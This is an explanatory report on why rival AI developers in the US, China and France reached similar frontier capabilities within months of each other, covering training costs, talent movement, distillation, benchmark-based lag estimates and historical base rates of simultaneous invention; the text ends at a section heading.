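# Why Rival Developers Reached Similar Frontier AI Capabilities Within Months of Each Other, 2023 to 2025

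## Who built frontier models, and the rival explanations for their close timing

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest measured capability at the time of its release. The best-known ones are large language models, programs that produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. OpenAI, an American company, released GPT-4 in March 2023, and for several months no rival had anything as capable. By the end of 2025, companies in the United States, China and France had released models of comparable ability, many within months of each other, although American export rules kept the most advanced chips from the Chinese companies. A developer's lag is the number of months between when anyone first reached a given level of capability and when that developer did.

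Romero (2024), in *The GPT-4 Generation*, asked why GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had all reached about the same level. Seven months later, Benaich (2024), in *State of AI Report 2024*, listed the converging performance of the leading laboratories first among the year's findings.

### How developers make a frontier model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) used to compute a prediction from input text. Nearly all current models use the transformer design, in which an "attention" mechanism determines which parts of the input matter most for predicting the next word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, describes development as a series of stages that often overlap.

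Staff and outside data workers first collect a huge number of text examples, mostly from the internet, then remove duplicates and harmful material. In pretraining, the model predicts what comes next in this text, piece by piece, and an algorithm adjusts its weights slightly after each mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, either graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from the American company Nvidia, or Google's own tensor processing units. The resulting base model contains a great deal of information but has not been trained to be useful.

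Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which staff train the base model further on chosen examples. Then comes reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a reward signal strengthens the good ones. The reward can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. Training against automatic checks produces reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer. Post-training has traditionally needed less computing and more labour than pretraining.

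The developer then releases the model. The developer may sell access through a website or programming interface, or may publish the weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Either way, rivals can now see what the model does.

Chips are the largest expense. Developers measure training compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert it into money as follows:

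cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. If the chips reach a quarter of that peak, a training run of 4 × 10^24 operations needs about 4.5 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $9 million.

The final training run is a small part of the cost, however. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that roughly a tenth of it went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Most of the money is therefore spent finding out what works, and a competitor who learns this some other way can avoid much of the expense.

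Staff cost far less than chips but are hard to replace. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* presents case histories of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and eight similar models. For the average project of this kind, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries, though the estimate could be off by a factor of five either way. A core team still needed at least two years of collective experience in training models with billions of weights. A few people can hold this expertise, and they can change employers.

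### The developers

Five American companies matter most. OpenAI makes the GPT models, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, makes Claude. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released the Llama models with open weights. Elon Musk started xAI, which makes Grok, in 2023, and it is now part of his rocket company, SpaceX.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates each developer's computing capacity at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip: about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for xAI. The ranges are wide, and those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap almost entirely. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of this hardware and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon,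 Google and Oracle. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

In China, DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, and the retail and cloud company Alibaba makes the Qwen models. Moonshot AI makes Kimi. Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai, came out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and makes the GLM series. MiniMax, a smaller company, is often cited because it published its accounts when it listed its shares. Most of these companies release open weights, and most have far less computing power than American developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

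Europe's main entrant is Mistral AI, which former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded in Paris in 2023. In *Pathways to AGI*, Fletcher and Khan (2026) describe its origins as a "European personnel pathway" and the whole industry as an insular ecosystem.

### Level, method and profile

The word "convergence" covers three different things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

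Level is how capable a model is overall. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, for example, measures it by combining scores on 39 tests into a single number. Method is the network design, data and training recipe the developer used. Two developers can reach the same level by different methods. For example, one might buy more chips while the other gets more capability from each unit of training compute (higher compute efficiency). Profile is the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses.

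Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, define the difference between level and profile precisely. They write a model's skills as a list of numbers, one for each category such as coding or mathematics, and treat the list as an arrow. They measure how similar two profiles are by the cosine of the angle between their arrows, which doesn't depend on the arrows' lengths. A model with skills (2, 1) and a stronger one with (4, 2) have a cosine of 1, so their profiles match. Models with (2, 1) and (1, 2) are equally strong in total, but their profiles differ, with a cosine of 0.8.

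Raman and colleagues then model developers who divide their investment among skills so as to win head-to-head comparisons with rivals, net of cost. Developers who turn money into skills in similar ways end up with similar skill profiles, while lasting differences in which skills each can build cheaply can keep their profiles different. But they also construct a case in which two developers with very different production technology end up with almost identical profiles (a cosine similarity of 0.99999), because both compete under a single scoring rule that gives 35% of the weight to one skill and 65% to the other. Similar profiles can therefore arise from a shared scoring rule, without copying or a common method. The model leaves out most of what happens inside a laboratory, so it shows only that this could have happened.

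How much a shared profile means also depends on why scores on different tests rise together. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one general dimension accounts for about half the variation in test scores. A much smaller dimension, of only borderline statistical significance, separates Anthropic's models from the rest, as they are strong at acting as software agents but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. If a single ability drives all the scores, any two models of equal level will automatically have similar profiles. If developers must instead work on each skill separately, matching profiles mean that they chose the same skills, perhaps because they had the same customers. The post presents the Anthropic dimension as slight evidence for separate skills.

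### Five explanations

Shared inputs are the chips, web text, software and data contractors that several developers use. When a new generation of chips reaches several companies in one year, they can all train larger models that year, and their results improve together. In the online discussion *Things that confuse me about the current AI market*, one participant asked whether staff leaving the leaders had spread "secret sauce" through the industry. Another replied that there was little to spread, and that money, data and computing clusters were the only real hurdle. The obvious difficulty for this view is that Chinese developers had fewer and worse chips.

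Published methods are a second possible cause. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017. Rethink Priorities distinguishes open publication, where a developer releases the model or method; replication, where a rival rebuilds it to the same design; and incremental research, where a rival changes an existing method slightly and gets something as good or better. Its case histories describe a "diffusion cascade", in which published data sets, software tools and smaller models make it easier to reproduce a large model that remains secret. Publication helps the leaders too. Epoch AI points out that the big laboratories still follow the academic literature and can copy a weaker rival's open model as readily as that rival can copy them.

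People who change employers take with them knowledge that papers leave out, including what economists call tacit knowledge, the know-how a person has never fully written down. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites direct evidence that firms gain technology by recruiting engineers from better-informed employers. A non-disclosure agreement can protect a specific document or figure, but according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) it does not prevent a researcher from taking general methods and expertise to the next job. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading companies as one tightly connected ecosystem. People also move from weaker laboratories to stronger ones, so hiring may narrow a gap or widen it.

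Copying through outputs means distillation, which is training one model on the answers of another. The term here includes training on answers that a company buys or collects from a rival's public service. The student model learns to imitate the teacher's answers without access to the teacher's weights or its developer's methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that distillation cannot by itself advance the state of the art, because it depends on a teacher that already exists. It can spread advanced abilities quickly, though, even from closed models. Distillation can explain why a follower arrives soon after the leader, but not who goes first.

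The remaining possibility is independent convergence, in which developers reached the same result without learning from each other how to reach it or that it was possible. This is compatible with shared inputs. Two teams with the same chips and textbooks may find the same method at about the same time because the means became available to both at once.

### Degrees of independence

The mathematician Wiener described a case of nearly independent discovery in *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*. During the Second World War, the same kind of integral equation came up in three unrelated military projects, in different places and at different levels of secrecy. The teams could not learn from one another, so the solution in effect had to be discovered three times. Wiener estimated the delay at six months to a year and probably much more. The teams were not fully independent, since they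 shared the mathematics of their day, and Wiener added that in one case very slight consultation would have shown that the equation was bound to arise.

A student model that trains on a rival's answers is at the other extreme. In intermediate cases, a developer may follow a published recipe, or study a released model's behaviour to work out how it was built. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the latter as the usual pattern, in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others identify the advance and reverse-engineer it.

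Or a developer may learn only that a goal is reachable, while the method stays secret. The speed-up that rivals gain from this knowledge is the existence-proof effect. After the bombing of Hiroshima, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work. Geographers call the general pattern stimulus diffusion, which Macmillan's *Cultural Diffusion* defines as the spread of an underlying idea when the specific trait fails to spread. A company with this knowledge stops dividing its experiments among many uncertain directions and puts its chips and people behind the one it knows can work.

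GPT-3 shows why the middle cases matter. Google and DeepMind, then separate laboratories, already had the engineers, data and chips for such a model. Rethink Priorities concludes that they held back because they did not see how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Across the cases it studied, it found that publicity about GPT-3's abilities sped up rivals more than any other factor, including donated computing and free software. It estimates that if OpenAI had published nothing, another developer would have taken about six months, with a range of one to 18, to discover either an equally capable model or the scaling laws behind it. These estimates are one researcher's judgements about events that did not happen, and the range is too wide to distinguish near-simultaneous discovery from a long monopoly.

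### What each explanation predicts

Each explanation implies different lags, methods, and model mistakes, and a different effect on a developer that loses access to one channel. The existence-proof effect has its own row, separate from the five explanations, because a developer that learns only that a goal is reachable has neither copied a method nor converged independently.

| Explanation | Lags | Methods | Errors | A developer cut off from the channel |
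|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared inputs | Short among developers with equal access to chips and data | Similar where the same hardware and software favour them | Common errors that come from common web text | Falls behind, unless it raises compute efficiency |
| Published methods | Short after a detailed paper or open-weight release, longer after a secret advance | The same documented techniques | No extra overlap | Loses ground when leaders stop publishing |
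| Movement of people | Shorter after hires from the leader | Unpublished techniques reappear at the new employer | No extra overlap | Lags more if it hires few people from rivals |
| Copying through outputs | Follower always trails its teacher | Similar behaviour after post-training, possibly different pretraining | The teacher's own peculiar errors reappear | Slows when it loses access to the teacher |
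| Existence-proof effect | A burst of similar models after one announcement | Same goal, often different routes | No extra overlap | Loses little, as long as the news gets through |
| Independent convergence | Unrelated to rivals' announcements, and some projects start before them | Similar only where the problem dictates it | No extra overlap beyond common data | Loses nothing |

A short lag alone does little to separate the explanations, since every explanation in the table allows one. The most informative lags are those too short for copying. Epoch AI observes that a company that knew a rival's recipe on the day of release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, plus time to find out what works. A comparable model that appears within weeks must therefore come from work that began earlier, which points to shared inputs, earlier leaks or independent development. Two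 models may also repeat the same mistake because both found it on the web, so shared errors are better evidence of copying when they are arbitrary and have no common source in the training text.

Denain and Wu also predict that companies that learn from the frontier should need fewer experiments and so devote a larger share of their research computing to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, with a share of about 23% compared with OpenAI's 10%. Zhipu, at about 12%, does not clearly fit. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers only three companies and each figure has a wide margin of error.

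## Benchmark records: how many months separated the developers

Measuring the lag between developers requires a scale that covers models from different years and companies. No single benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) provides one, because a test that separates one year's best models is often too easy for the next year's, and companies rarely run their models on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore merge many benchmarks into one scale. Both borrow from item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who have answered different questions.

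### One scale from many tests

CAISI (2026) treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. Every model has an ability θ, every task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of a task solves it half the time. CAISI searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which in spring 2026 covered 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, B's results put A and C on a common scale.

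The odds of success, p ÷ (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in ability. CAISI spaces its scale so that 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of 28 points. The difference of 460 points is 2.3 steps of 200, and 3^2.3 is about 12, so GPT-5.5 has about 12 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. (A later CAISI report describes the spacing as tenfold per 400 points, which gives 14.)

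The formula gives GPT-5.5 twelve times DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds of solving a task. That means a chance of nearly 60% on a task where DeepSeek has 10%, and more than 99% where DeepSeek has 95%. The same difference in ability looks large on hard tasks and very small on easy ones, so comparisons of raw scores depend heavily on the choice of tests.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method:

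score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A shallow benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones over a wider range than a steep one, whose ceiling models soon reach. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out any model with three scores or fewer. Google DeepMind funded the work and some of its researchers took part, though Epoch AI holds full rights over the index. By mid-2026 the index drew on more than 50 benchmarks.

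Adding the same constant to every C and every D does not change the predicted scores, so the zero point is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 points to OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025).

The method assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false but accept for simplicity. They also compared their scores with a separate measure, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length. The formula's errors on some benchmarks are consistent with Claude models being relatively stronger at software and weaker at images, and Google's Gemini models the reverse. A lag on the ECI therefore reflects overall capability, and the lag in a particular skill may be longer or shorter.

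### How long each leader lasted

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from its release on 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. No model has since led for 100 days. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o1 next with 98 days, then o1-mini with 96, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 84 and GPT-5 with 61. From Claude 3 Opus to June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that leaders replaced each other faster but by smaller margins. Scores are also close together on LM Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

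The count of 17 makes the race look tighter than it was. Epoch AI records a new leader whenever the top score rises, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 161 points against 160 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, ProPakistani reported. Epoch AI estimates that counting only statistically significant changes would moderately lengthen several of the leads.

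It also counts models rather than companies, so the lead can pass between two models from the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini, and together they kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days, from September 2024 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. OpenAI therefore held the lead for more than six months after GPT-4's long run had ended, although no single model did.

### Lags by country and by company

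Every model that led the ECI between 2023 and the end of 2025 came from an American company. Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, with a gap that ranged from four to 14 months. For each day, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model so far and calculated how long it had been since the best American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

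Under this rule, the lag grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model is released, then drops. Part of the spread between four and 14 months therefore comes from the timing of releases.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). There was no measurable gap for a few weeks in the summer of 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until o1-mini appeared. For January to May 2026 Epoch AI found an average lag of four months.

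Open-weight models trailed by three months and Chinese models by seven, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights. American and French open models, such as Llama, account for some of the difference. The studies also used different rules for when a model had caught up. In the open-weight studies, a model has caught up once its score is not significantly worse than the older leader's, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, had matched GPT-4, with 126. When Epoch AI instead required a strictly higher score, the 2026 lag rose by half, from four months to six.

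The following table applies the plain definition of lag to individual companies in 2025. The scores are from Epoch AI's index as it stood at the end of that year, and the lag is the number of months since the first model scored at least as high. The dates for o1-mini and o3-pro come from the record of leaders.

| Developer and model | Released | ECI (interval) | First model at that level | Lag in months |
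|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | July 2025 | 147.4 (145.1–149.4) | o3-pro, June 2025 | 1 |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-235B-Thinking | July 2025 | 145.3 (141.9–148.4) | o3, April 2025 | 3 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 (146.7–152.5) | GPT-5, August 2025 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, V3.2-Exp | September 2025 | 144.7 (141.4–148.6) | o3, April 2025 | 5 |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 145.1 (142.8–147.0) | o3, April 2025 | 7 |
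| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 132.7 (126.7–134.9) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 7 |
| Mistral AI, Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | 134.9 (124.9–136.5) | o1-mini, September 2024 | 8 |

The order doesn't follow the number of chips or nationality. Meta had far more computing power than Moonshot or DeepSeek but lagged as long as Moonshot, and Alibaba's lag was shorter than Anthropic's in this snapshot. However, the intervals are wide enough that differences of a month or two mean little.

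Mistral Medium 3, a European model, scored 134.9, almost the same as the 134.1 of the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released six and a half months earlier, in October 2024. Measured from o1-mini, which had passed that level a month before Claude did, the lag is nearly eight months. But Mistral's interval is wide, and its low end of 124.9 is below GPT-4's score of 125.8, so the data can't exclude a lag of more than two years. The central estimate puts Mistral about as far behind as the average Chinese developer, although Mistral faced no export controls on its chips.

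### Points and months

A gap in points and a lag in months can move in opposite directions. Between the two fixed points of the ECI, the frontier rose 20 points in less than 14 months, or about 1.5 points a month. At that pace, the average gap of seven points that Epoch AI found between open-weight and leading models in October 2025 would amount to nearly five months. But the frontier rises in jumps and stays flat between releases.

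While GPT-4 led, the frontier did not advance for almost a year. A company that came within a point of it in January 2024 would still have been ten months behind. On 18 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 154.0 points against the previous best of 150.3. Every follower fell almost four points further behind that day, but its lag in months did not change.

ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the American performance lead shrank from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after averaging 10% to 15% over the previous year. A percentage gap depends on where the scale starts. In September 2025 DeepSeek's best model had 144.7 ECI points and GPT-5 had 150, a difference of 3.5%. If Epoch AI had chosen 30 and 50 as the scale's fixed points instead of 130 and 150, the same models would have had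 44.7 and 50, a difference of nearly 11%. On tests with a maximum score, the gap also shrinks as both sides approach the maximum, whether or not the follower is catching up.

A gap in months is easier to interpret, but it can be measured backward or forward. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the commentator scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking gap (how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now) from the forward-looking one (how long the follower will take to reach the leaders' current level). Nearly all published estimates are backward-looking, because a forward-looking one requires a forecast. If the leaders have sped up since releasing the model the follower now matches, the backward-looking gap will be smaller.

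### Public tests, private tests and leaked questions

Developers know the public benchmarks. The questions may end up in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, or a company may keep adjusting its model until the scores rise. A private benchmark is harder to prepare for because its questions stay off the internet.

The blog analysis *How far behind are open models?* compared closed and open-weight models on nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark it set a series of thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and found when the first closed and first open-weight models crossed each one. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed some of the same ones 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. Across about 110 such pairs, open-weight models in 2026 were four to six months behind on the public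 benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The lag on both sets of benchmarks was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and has grown since.

The most natural reading is that open-weight developers prepare for public tests more than their closed rivals do. Several features of the private tests, though, could exaggerate the lag:

- OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and has access to most of them.
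- Closed models receive the questions of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, through their developers' own servers, so some may have leaked to those developers.
- Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may perform slightly worse.

The analysis also needed a judgement on each pair, because few benchmarks test every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and the human researchers overruled some. The difference between four to six months and eight to ten months is probably in the right direction, but its size is uncertain.

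CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show the same pattern within one evaluation. Figures are percentages of tasks solved.

| Test | Questions | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | Public | 100 | 90 | 97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96 | 87 | 90 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | Public | 81 | 73 | 74 |
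| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | Public | 71 | 32 | 32 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private | 78 | 41 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | not tested | 46 |

DeepSeek trailed GPT-5.5 by three to seven points on the first three tests and by more than 30 on the rest. Leaked questions aren't needed to explain the difference, since harder tests separate models that score about the same on easier ones. The hacking puzzles are public and still show one of the largest gaps, though CAISI estimated DeepSeek's score on them from only part of the test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, also drops from 73% on SWE-Bench Verified to 41% on PortBench, almost exactly as DeepSeek does.

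### Results that developers select

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, lagged the frontier range from two to eight months, depending on who chose the tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. DeepSeek's technical paper, quoted in Chris McGuire's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), put V4 three to six months behind the frontier. CAISI put it eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

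CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not pick tests on which DeepSeek did badly. It also ran the model on hardware it rented and reproduced DeepSeek's reported GPQA-Diamond score, which makes a faulty setup unlikely. But the result depends on how CAISI weighted the tests. Five fields count equally, and abstract reasoning is measured by ARC-AGI-2 alone, so that one set of puzzles counts as much as all the mathematics tests together. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, and CAISI belongs to a government that regards Chinese developers as rivals. The eight-month estimate is better evidence than the two-month one, but it applies to a particular mixture of skills.

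The mix of benchmarks affects the measured gap because Chinese models were much closer in some fields than in others. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, three months after GPT-5 came out. Kimi scored 93% on a set of competition mathematics problems, against GPT-5's 92%, so on mathematics alone Moonshot would appear to have caught up in three months. Kimi was slightly behind on graduate science questions, with 84% against 87%, and far behind on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, with 40% against 74%.

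A later Moonshot flagship, Kimi K3, raised the same problem in July 2026. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results, in which K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or the use of software tools. None tested long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, K3 trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

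Z.ai made a similar claim for GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, which it ranked between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. CAISI still rated it as probably the strongest open-weight model at its release, and as level in cybersecurity with Opus 4.6, which was then four months old.

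### Models that stay inside the company

Benchmark records start when outsiders can use a model, and its developer may have had it for months by then. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. If the lags in the table above are counted from the announcement, Alibaba's grows from three months to seven and DeepSeek's from five to nine. Rivals also knew from December that such scores were possible, so the existence-proof effect could have begun four months before the public record.

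The delay was similar in 2026. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company announced it on 7 April. Scaling01 estimates its ECI score at 161, although the February version may have differed from the announced one. The public first got access to a model of about that level when Claude Fable 5 came out in June, more than three months after Anthropic's staff did.

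Holding models back before release distorts the measured lags between companies only if some wait longer than others. Epoch AI suspects that the leading closed developers do wait longer, for reasons of safety, commerce or competition, and that its figures therefore understate the gap. Scaling01 thinks longer safety testing at American companies may add about a month. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how long they hold their models back, so the size of this correction is guesswork.

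### Estimates for 2026

Most estimates for the first seven months of 2026 fall between four and eight months.

| Estimate | Follower | Tests | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open-weight models | ECI | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models | Public benchmarks | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Best open-weight models | Private benchmarks | 8–10 |
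| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | 6 |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 | ECI, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 |
| scaling01, July | Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |

The drop from eight months to six in CAISI's figures may partly reflect catching up. But the two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because the July results include no test of abstract reasoning, where DeepSeek had trailed badly in May.

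Kimi K3 caused the sharpest disagreement. flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute thinks K3 overturned the accepted belief in a lag of six to eight months. His view rests on the Artificial Analysis index, which ranked K3 third in the world. Scaling01 objects that tool use and short coding tasks make up 58% of that index, and that it ignores how difficult each benchmark is. Scaling01 sees the index as a measure of everyday usefulness and the ECI as the better guide to general ability.

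Tests of hacking ability support the longer lag in at least that field. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government evaluators, K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, the strongest models gained full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, while K3 did so in none.

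Forecasts made in July 2026 were less favourable to the Chinese companies than the backward-looking figures. Scaling01 projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would each match Mythos Preview in late December 2026, almost nine months after its announcement. The trend for Chinese models as a group implied a lag of 11 months. These projections only extrapolate from past scores, and a single unexpectedly strong release would change them.

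In October, the state-owned *China Daily* put the performance gap at about 3%, the smallest on record, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The two reports are less contradictory than they sound, since a small performance gap can amount to a lag of several months, as it did a year earlier when DeepSeek's 3.5% gap on the ECI was also a five-month lag.

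## Theory and base rates: when rivals make the same advance at once

Near-simultaneous arrival is surprising only if separate developers would normally finish far apart. Researchers' estimates of how often independent teams make the same discovery range from about one in 5,000 to more than one in three. Most of the difference comes from which discoveries they count.

### Advances that are "in the air"

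In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Well-known examples of such inventions include calculus, which Newton and Leibniz each developed, and the telephone, for which Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the patent office within hours of each other in 1876. According to AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas held that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

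In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) named two preconditions for multiple discovery: the necessary knowledge and tools must have accumulated, and enough researchers must be paying attention to the problem. Both held for large language models by 2023. Google had published the transformer in 2017, Nvidia sold the chips needed to train the models, and GPT-3 had drawn several companies into the field.

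*Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes a passage in which Merton also held that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need special explanation. A discovery may have a single author, for instance, because rivals gave up when the first to finish published. This makes the claim hard to refute, since nobody can observe what the rivals would have found.

### Measured base rates

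A list of simultaneous discoveries shows that they happen but not how often, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person had. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count both. The best data come from structural biology. Scientists who work out a protein's three-dimensional shape almost always deposit it in the Protein Data Bank, usually in confidence until they publish. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had been working independently on closely related proteins, which happened for 2.9% of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

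*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (Potter, 2025) uses a very different sample, about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 that Wikipedia lists as historically important. Potter found more than one workable description or serious effort for 105 of them, and more than one success or near-success for 72. The table lists the second figure alongside four from Clancy's review.

| Population | What counts as a repeat | Share |
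|---|---|---|
| Academic projects, survey of 1966 | Another team publishes first | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | Two teams work independently on closely related proteins | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Two papers introduce the term in the same year | 5.6% |
| US patent applications, 1996–2012 | Two applicants dispute who invented first | 0.02% |
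| Major inventions, 1800–1970 | More than one success or near-success | 38% |

None of these is an exact measure. Clancy thinks the 5.6% is too high, because one author can use a new term in two papers, and prefers an estimate of 2% to 3%. The patent figure counts only cases that reached a formal decision. Potter had to judge whether inventors knew of each other's work, and the records were often inconclusive. He left out purely derivative efforts, such as Thomas Hancock's process for vulcanising rubber, which Hancock developed after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber.

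Importance explains much of the gap between 3% and 38%. Clancy reports that papers on proteins with several discoverers received 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, describes a second study in which Hill and Stein estimated how valuable each protein structure looked before anyone had solved it. Structures that looked more valuable attracted more people, who also hurried. A structure at the 90th percentile of estimated value drew 30% more deposits than one at the 10th, and teams finished it two months sooner, though the quality of the work was lower.

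Small differences in the yearly chance of duplication add up. Clancy calculates that if the chance of somebody else publishing an idea is 2% to 3% a year, the chance that nobody does so in 20 years is 54% to 67%. At 10% a year, it is only 12%. In *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, Lemley goes further, writing that independent teams invent almost every significant technology at nearly the same time. Potter's count doesn't support a claim that broad, since he found no second effort of any kind for 85 of his 190 inventions.

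### The Poisson model

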